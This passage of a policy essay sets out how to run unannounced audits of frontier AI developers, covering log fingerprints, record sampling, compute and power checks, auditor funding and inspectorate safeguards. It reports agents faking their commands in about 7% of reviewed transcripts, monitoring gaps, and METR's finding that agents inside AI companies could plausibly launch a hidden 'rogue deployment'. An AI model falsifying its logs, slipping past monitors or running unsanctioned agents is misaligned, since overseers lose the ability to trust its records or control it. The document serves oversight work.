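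Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure at their fourth level, alongside mathematically verified software. A nightly list of fingerprints is a much cruder version that uses techniques programmers have relied on for decades. A developer could probably start doing this for its agent logs fairly soon.

Once the register holds last month's fingerprints, surprise mainly protects evidence that has no recorded history, such as that morning's settings and what people are prepared to say. The IAEA's "mailbox" for nuclear fuel plants works in much the same way, recording the operator's figures so that they cannot be changed later.

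A fingerprint can't show that a record was accurate when the system wrote it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators found signs that agents had faked their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The logging system therefore has to run on a machine the agents can't reach, and auditors should compare some transcripts with a separate record, such as network traffic.

### The day of the visit

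There is a one-in-60 chance of an audit on every working day, including the day after a visit, which comes to about four audits a year. The auditors' office draws the date privately and tells the four visiting auditors on the morning of the audit.

The four inspectors arrive at nine. One hands the company's lawyers a preservation notice, which obliges the company to suspend automatic deletion, and the office sends the cloud provider a similar notice at the same time. The other three go straight to the locked room and first copy the current permissions and monitor settings. They compare these with the past month's settings, whose fingerprints are in the register. Any setting changed just after the inspectors arrived is worth asking about.

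The auditors then run a live test by starting a harmless agent that tries to open a decoy file labelled as model weights. They check whether the monitor raises an alert and when a person looks at it. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tests can set off false alarms and disrupt real work, and suggest that developers tag the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts. But staff who can see the tag know which alerts to handle with extra care. It would be better to give one senior security officer the list of tests and the power to call one off, and have that officer tell nobody else until the 24 hours are over.

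The auditors draw 300 records of runs from the last three months. They use a random number that a third party publishes that morning, such as a lottery result, so neither side can influence the selection. For each record, they check whether a monitor covered the run, whether it raised an alert and, if so, how long passed before a person looked at it.

They also interview some of the people named in those records, on the same day if possible, before anyone can agree on a shared account. Specific questions work better than general ones, because an engineer with a stock answer about the company's review process may not have one for why an alert from 14 August sat unopened for three days. The auditors should also interview people whose records look fine, partly to protect the others from being singled out.

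Sampling limits the exposure of trade secrets, because three hundred records out of millions reveal little about how a company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about training environments, which are sensitive mainly in bulk. For code too valuable to show to any outsider, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a possible form of managed access in which an AI system reads everything and reports to the inspectors only what bears on compliance. Scher notes that somebody has to check that the review ran on the right files, and that the reviewing system must be hard to fool and must not be working against the inspectors. Until those problems are solved, I would use the AI system to decide which files need a human reader, and have auditors read a few randomly chosen files that it cleared.

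The audit causes only modest disruption, and no training run has to stop. Reading 300 records at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, or between two and three days for four people. The company loses some hours of its engineers' time to interviews and a good deal of its lawyers' time, as it would in an announced audit.

After the audit, the developer can correct factual errors in a draft report. The final report gives the number of records drawn, the number of breaches, and every record that the company couldn't or wouldn't produce. Missing records have to count as failures, since otherwise a company would have a reason to lose records that show breaches. Financial auditors do something similar, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Developers may also fear that the auditors' papers will end up in court, as when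 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. The two sides can agree that the auditors will warn the company of any such demand, but the auditors would still have to obey a court order.

### How much 300 records can tell

If a share $r$ of the records shows a breach, and the auditors draw $m$ of them at random, the chance that they draw at least one breach is

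$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^m$$

If a share $r$ of records contain breaches and auditors draw $m$ records at random, each draw misses with probability $1 - r$, and the audit finds no breach only if all $m$ draws miss. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore $P = 1 - (1 - r)^m$. With breaches in 1% of records and 300 draws, $P = 1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Share of records with a breach | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
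|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A random sample of 300 works about as well for 10 million records as for 100,000, so auditors would not need a larger sample just because a company's agents produce logs day and night.

If the auditors recognise only 80% of the breaches they see, their chance of catching one falls from 95% to 91%, and they need 373 draws to get back to 95%. This effect is small compared with the effect of breaches being rare.

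If auditors find no breach in 300 randomly chosen records, they can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. In 10 million records, there could still be nearly 100,000 breaches. And if only one of a million runs went badly wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including it. Random sampling is useful for detecting frequent breaches, but to find a single disastrous event, auditors need alerts, incident reports and people willing to tell them about it.

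Auditors are more likely to find a serious breach if they sample more heavily where a breach would do the most harm. Suppose a million agent runs include 2,000 that could reach model weights, and 40 of these went unmonitored. Auditors who draw 300 runs at random from the full million have about a 1% chance of including one of the 40, but drawing all 300 from the 2,000 raises the chance to over 99%.

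The developer's own labels determine which runs belong to the 2,000, so a run wrongly marked as harmless would be left out of the heavier sampling. METR found mislabelled traffic at Anthropic. The auditors should therefore reserve some draws for the full million runs and check whether the labels are right.

### Records and sites that nobody declared

This arithmetic assumes that the breach left a record and that the record was in the pool. If the company never logged the run, the chance of finding it is zero, whatever the sample size.

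An honest developer can still have gaps in its records and monitoring. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because containers (the sealed environments in which the agents worked) had reset or runs had ended early. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but a percentage like that depends entirely on what the company counts as traffic. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cyber evaluations where the attack began.

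The best check is a record that somebody else keeps for a different purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based ways of overseeing AI by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. They show how many chips a customer used, for how long and in what configuration, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep them accurate. But each company's records cover only its own services, so they miss the developer's own data centres and any chips it rents from other providers.

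Suppose the bills show that a developer used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour), but its internal records account for only 90 million. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the unexplained 10 million chip-hours amount to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is more than the $10^{25}$ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An auditor who dismisses the 10% discrepancy as sloppy bookkeeping could therefore miss an entire large model. Innocent discrepancies will also be common, since METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their own use of computing power.

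Electricity meters are another source of evidence, because a large training run draws high power steadily for weeks and data centres already measure their power use. Inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by meter readings alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Software that combines power data with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work.

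The ideal record would come from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version is 18 months to four years away and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it, so an audit in 2027 can't depend on this technology.

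An inspector visiting the data centre can't see what the chips are computing, but she can count them, compare serial numbers with purchase records, read the power meter and look for rooms that aren't on the plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras, already standard in data centres, to show that nobody removes chips or tampers with monitoring equipment between visits. Since chips are slow to move, inspectors can give a day's notice and let the operator arrange escorts, which removes most of the security objection without weakening the inspection much. They would want to arrive unannounced only to check what is running at that moment.

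Undeclared sites are harder to inspect. The same work proposes looking for them through suppliers of specialised data-centre parts, news reports, social media and satellite images, including infrared images that show waste heat. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites, so their right of entry would need to cover buildings the developer says aren't its own. All of these methods would work less well if developers spread training over many small clusters.

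Auditors also can't inspect every computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding machines that are too small to support a large training run, then verifying what the rest are doing. This makes sense for large training runs but works badly for research, much of which is small. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were made with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Eight chips fit in a single server, and if a developer hid one to do work it had promised not to do, auditors would probably have to learn about it from someone who worked there.

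## Who should appoint, pay and protect the auditors

Auditors who depend on the developer for their next job can write a worthless report even if they arrive on a random day and draw a perfect sample. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' work.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

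Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample its chimney emissions and wastewater, and send their readings to the state's pollution control board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

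Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

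Working with the board, the researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put a random 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an audit firm at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the firm a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
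- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while repeat measurements showed 59% over. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where an invented number would be unlikely to attract attention.

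The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them. So the new rules changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

Temporary clean-ups can explain little of the original 29% false compliance. Plants in both groups knew their audit dates in advance, so a plant could have cut its pollution for the auditor and let it rise again before the surprise repeat visit, making an honest report look false. But only about 5 points of false compliance remained among plants under the new rules, which had the same opportunity.

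The plants also polluted less, although this result is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the board saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cutting pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also make the average drop look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

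The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't separate their effects. The bonus probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They followed the reform for only two years, and warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked.

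### A market with about five developers

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

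The proposal's weak point is that membership would be voluntary, so an unhappy company could stop paying. A compulsory levy would fix that. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors between companies after a set period. Gujarat already had such a limit, but auditors still filed false readings, so rotation seems to do little while the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI labs, of which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five. If three evaluators are competent to do a job and one has a conflict of interest, the lottery is between two. Even that small lottery stops a developer from picking the more lenient evaluator or threatening to replace the one it is assigned. Evaluators need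 weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Evaluators in a small market also have reputations to protect, but Duflo and colleagues take American experience to suggest that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

It would be better to repeat part of every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits in full. With five developers audited four times a year, repeating a fifth of the 20 audits would leave most developers unchecked in some years. Suppose instead that the first team reads 300 records and passes 15 bad ones as clean, and a second team rereads a random 60 of the 300. The second team has about a 97% chance of drawing at least one of the 15.

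Paying auditors a bonus when a second team confirms their findings works for questions with a right answer, such as whether somebody reviewed an alert within 24 hours. It works badly for whether a model is safe to release, because two honest teams can disagree, and the bonus would mostly reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think.

The Gujarat board also had power over the plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten. Even an honest report on an AI developer will change little unless someone has both the power and the will to act on it.

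### Four possible holders of the power

A government inspectorate is the natural body to hold a right of entry, because the law can give officials powers that a contractor would struggle to get. Governments also have weapons specialists and classified intelligence. Khan argues that with only about five labs to examine, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. However, governments lack access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent, and civil service pay will presumably make that talent hard to hire.

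In an early estimate from 2024, Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body auditing AI developers in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people. They counted auditing staff at American regulators and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. The counts were about 1,800 for aviation, which implied 600 to 900 people for AI; 1,200 for medical devices, which implied 100 to 200; and 40 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which implied 1,250 to 2,000.

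A range that wide is only a rough guide, and revenue is a poor measure of how much there is to inspect. Staffing depends more on the kind of work. Stein and colleagues assume that testing a model for a single type of threat can take up to a dozen auditors. Unannounced audits of records need far fewer people. Twenty visits a year, each occupying four auditors for a month including preparation and the report, would require about seven full-time staff. A government could therefore start surprise audits well before it could test every model itself.

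Licensed private auditors under a public supervisor normally check company accounts, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar system for AI. Private firms can pay more and grow faster than a ministry. Stein and colleagues think these firms suit audits of governance and security, where other industries have mature methods, but would leave tests that need access to a model's internals mainly to public bodies. The main danger is a repeat of what happened in Gujarat, where auditors also had licences and a public supervisor. Khan adds that an annual audit against the developer's own safety framework wouldn't reveal whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. She suggests giving a regulator the unredacted version in confidence.

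Nonprofit evaluators have much of the relevant skill today, but few staff. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. Between March and June 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. By early November it had also published two pre-release model evaluations and two reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, besides its work at OpenAI. An organisation of that size can't also make regular surprise visits to five developers.

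Donations pay for most of this. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts neither payment from frontier developers nor donations from their staff. Not every nonprofit has such varied support. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the group, which tracks AI progress but isn't an auditor, received $22.7 million from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. An auditor could be as reluctant to offend a donor that large as to offend a client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Pooled funding could provide one, but it wouldn't give them access if a developer refused.

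In a mixed system, an inspectorate has the right of entry, chooses the date, pays for the inspection and publishes the report, while contractors supply most of the technical skill. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under contracts agreed in advance, so that officials can call on them quickly. The inspectorate would still need some strong technical staff to tell when a contractor had missed something.

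| Holder | Expertise | Pay | Speed | Secrecy | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectorate | Strong on weapons, weaker on new models | Below developers' | Slow to hire, quick to enter | Clearances and criminal penalties | Good against developers, weaker against ministers |
| Licensed private auditors | Strong on controls and security | Competitive | Quick to grow | Contracts and licence rules | Poor if the client chooses and pays |
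| Nonprofits with pooled funds | Strong, but few people | Depends on the fund | Quick if the developer agrees | Contracts, small security teams | Good on findings, poor on access |
| Mixed | Strong if officials can judge the work | Competitive for contractors | Quick once contracts exist | More people to vet | Good if a lottery assigns contractors |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody has compared the four in practice. The mixed system looks best for the next few years, mainly because a government can pass a law faster than it can train a hundred specialists. It should include the Gujarat rules, because a contractor that sells consulting to the developer, as Accenture does to Anthropic, or hopes to do so, has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor the developer hired.

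None of the four would have mature methods either. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results get less accurate as testers move from a single model to systems of many agents. Inspectors would get more reliable results by checking whether a company did what it promised.

### Which protections have held

An inspectorate also needs protection from the government that created it. The cases in earlier chapters test all of the eight usual protections except penalties for delay. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five of the eight.

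| Protection | What it should prevent | A body that has it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access with almost no exceptions | Narrower definitions of what inspectors may see | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | For a while; refusals returned by 2026 |
| Fixed terms | Dismissal after a bad finding | The same Board | Partly; members served their terms, but four of five seats are empty |
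| Protected budget or staff | Slow starvation | The same Board, with a minimum of 110 staff | Yes, roughly |
| Direct line to the legislature | Refusals that nobody hears about | The same Board, with reports every six months | Yes, but access did not return |
| Publication by default | Buried findings | The Pentagon's weapons testing office | No; readers now need an access card |
| Rule for a missing quorum | Paralysis | The same Board | Partly; staff can still require reports from the department |
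| Penalties for delay | Stalling | European Commission | Untested here; its known fines were for a broken seal and deleted messages |
| Protected contact with staff | Frightened witnesses | US mine inspectorate | No, at Upper Big Branch |

The protections that held mostly did not depend on the cooperation of the people they constrained. For example, the Board can send its report to Congress without asking the Energy Department. Fixed terms protect members from dismissal, but they don't force a president to nominate successors. A duty to publish is also easily undermined when the department controls the website.

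Protected funding can fail in the same way. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut them through the yearly budget. In February 2025, its acting director declined to request the next instalment.

An AI inspectorate's law should say what happens when an official does nothing. If the government doesn't fill a seat within, say, 90 days, the most senior career inspector could take it until the government does. The levy could go to the inspectorate automatically. The legislature could hold a copy of every report and publish it after, say, 60 days unless a court agreed to a delay. A legislature could still repeal these rules, but it would have to vote in public.

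The inspectorate needs the power to penalize delays in access without asking permission from the department or company that is stalling. The Board has a right to "prompt and unfettered" access, but there is no fine for violating it. A daily fine that starts automatically after, say, four hours of delay would make stalling expensive. A court would need to be able to cancel the fine if the developer had a good reason for the delay.

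Inspectors' contact with staff is the hardest to protect. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared a search of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. A law could let employees speak to an inspector without telling their employer, and require the employer to justify dismissing them within a year of the conversation. Legal protection wasn't enough for the miners at Upper Big Branch, so inspectors should also interview some employees chosen at random.

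### The case against an inspectorate

Critics can fairly say that a government with the power to enter any AI developer without warning could use it to harass one. A president could send inspectors every week to a company that criticised him, or just hint that he might. Officials could also pass one company's methods to a favoured rival.

A lottery offers some protection, because outsiders can check its results. If five developers face equal odds and inspectors make 20 visits in a year, the chance that a given company receives 12 or more is about one in 10,000. The inspectorate should publish the count each year. A judge should approve extra visits after a complaint or an incident, because these fall outside the lottery. The *ex parte* warrant already provides for this. Keeping the inspectors separate from whoever decides on penalties would also help. None of these measures would stop a government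 willing to ignore its courts.

A second worry is that an inspectorate with access to every leading developer would attract foreign intelligence services. Even METR, a much smaller target, had two security incidents in 2026. Stein and colleagues would require security clearances for the most sensitive audits, partly because a report on a model's flaws can show others how to misuse it. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring classified knowledge into model testing don't yet exist in usable form.

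Under the audit design in the previous chapter, auditors read records on the developer's premises and can't open the model weights, so a thief who broke into the inspectorate would find its reports but not the weights. The reports could still describe weaknesses that a developer hadn't fixed, so the details of each weakness should stay in the developer's locked room until the developer has fixed it.

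Officials may also be too slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which she analyses, would require a government evaluation before each major release but would let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, releases could go ahead without being evaluated. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release, which gives the evaluators more power but makes their delays more disruptive. Surprise audits of records mostly avoid the choice between missed evaluations and delayed releases, because the developer keeps working while the auditors read.

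Capture is harder to avoid. Khan warns that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which in AI is usually the developer. OpenAI's proposal would even have the government develop some of its measurements with the firms it measures. Khan recommends open consultation and published reasons for each change. Those are sensible rules for standards, but they wouldn't stop an inspector from gradually coming to trust the engineers she sees every month. Repeating a fifth of each team's work, as in Gujarat, would at least show when she had started to overlook things.

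The last objection is that inspection favours large companies. Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that startups reach when they enter the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, near the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their second level. That is 1% of a $100 million AI budget, but only 0.01% of a $10 billion one.

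Koivula and Tlaie's levy would largely remove that difference. At 0.05%, the smaller company would pay $50,000, a twentieth of the cost of its own audit, and the larger one would pay $5 million. Large developers may object to subsidising their rivals' inspections, but they would find it harder to argue that the rules were designed to protect them.
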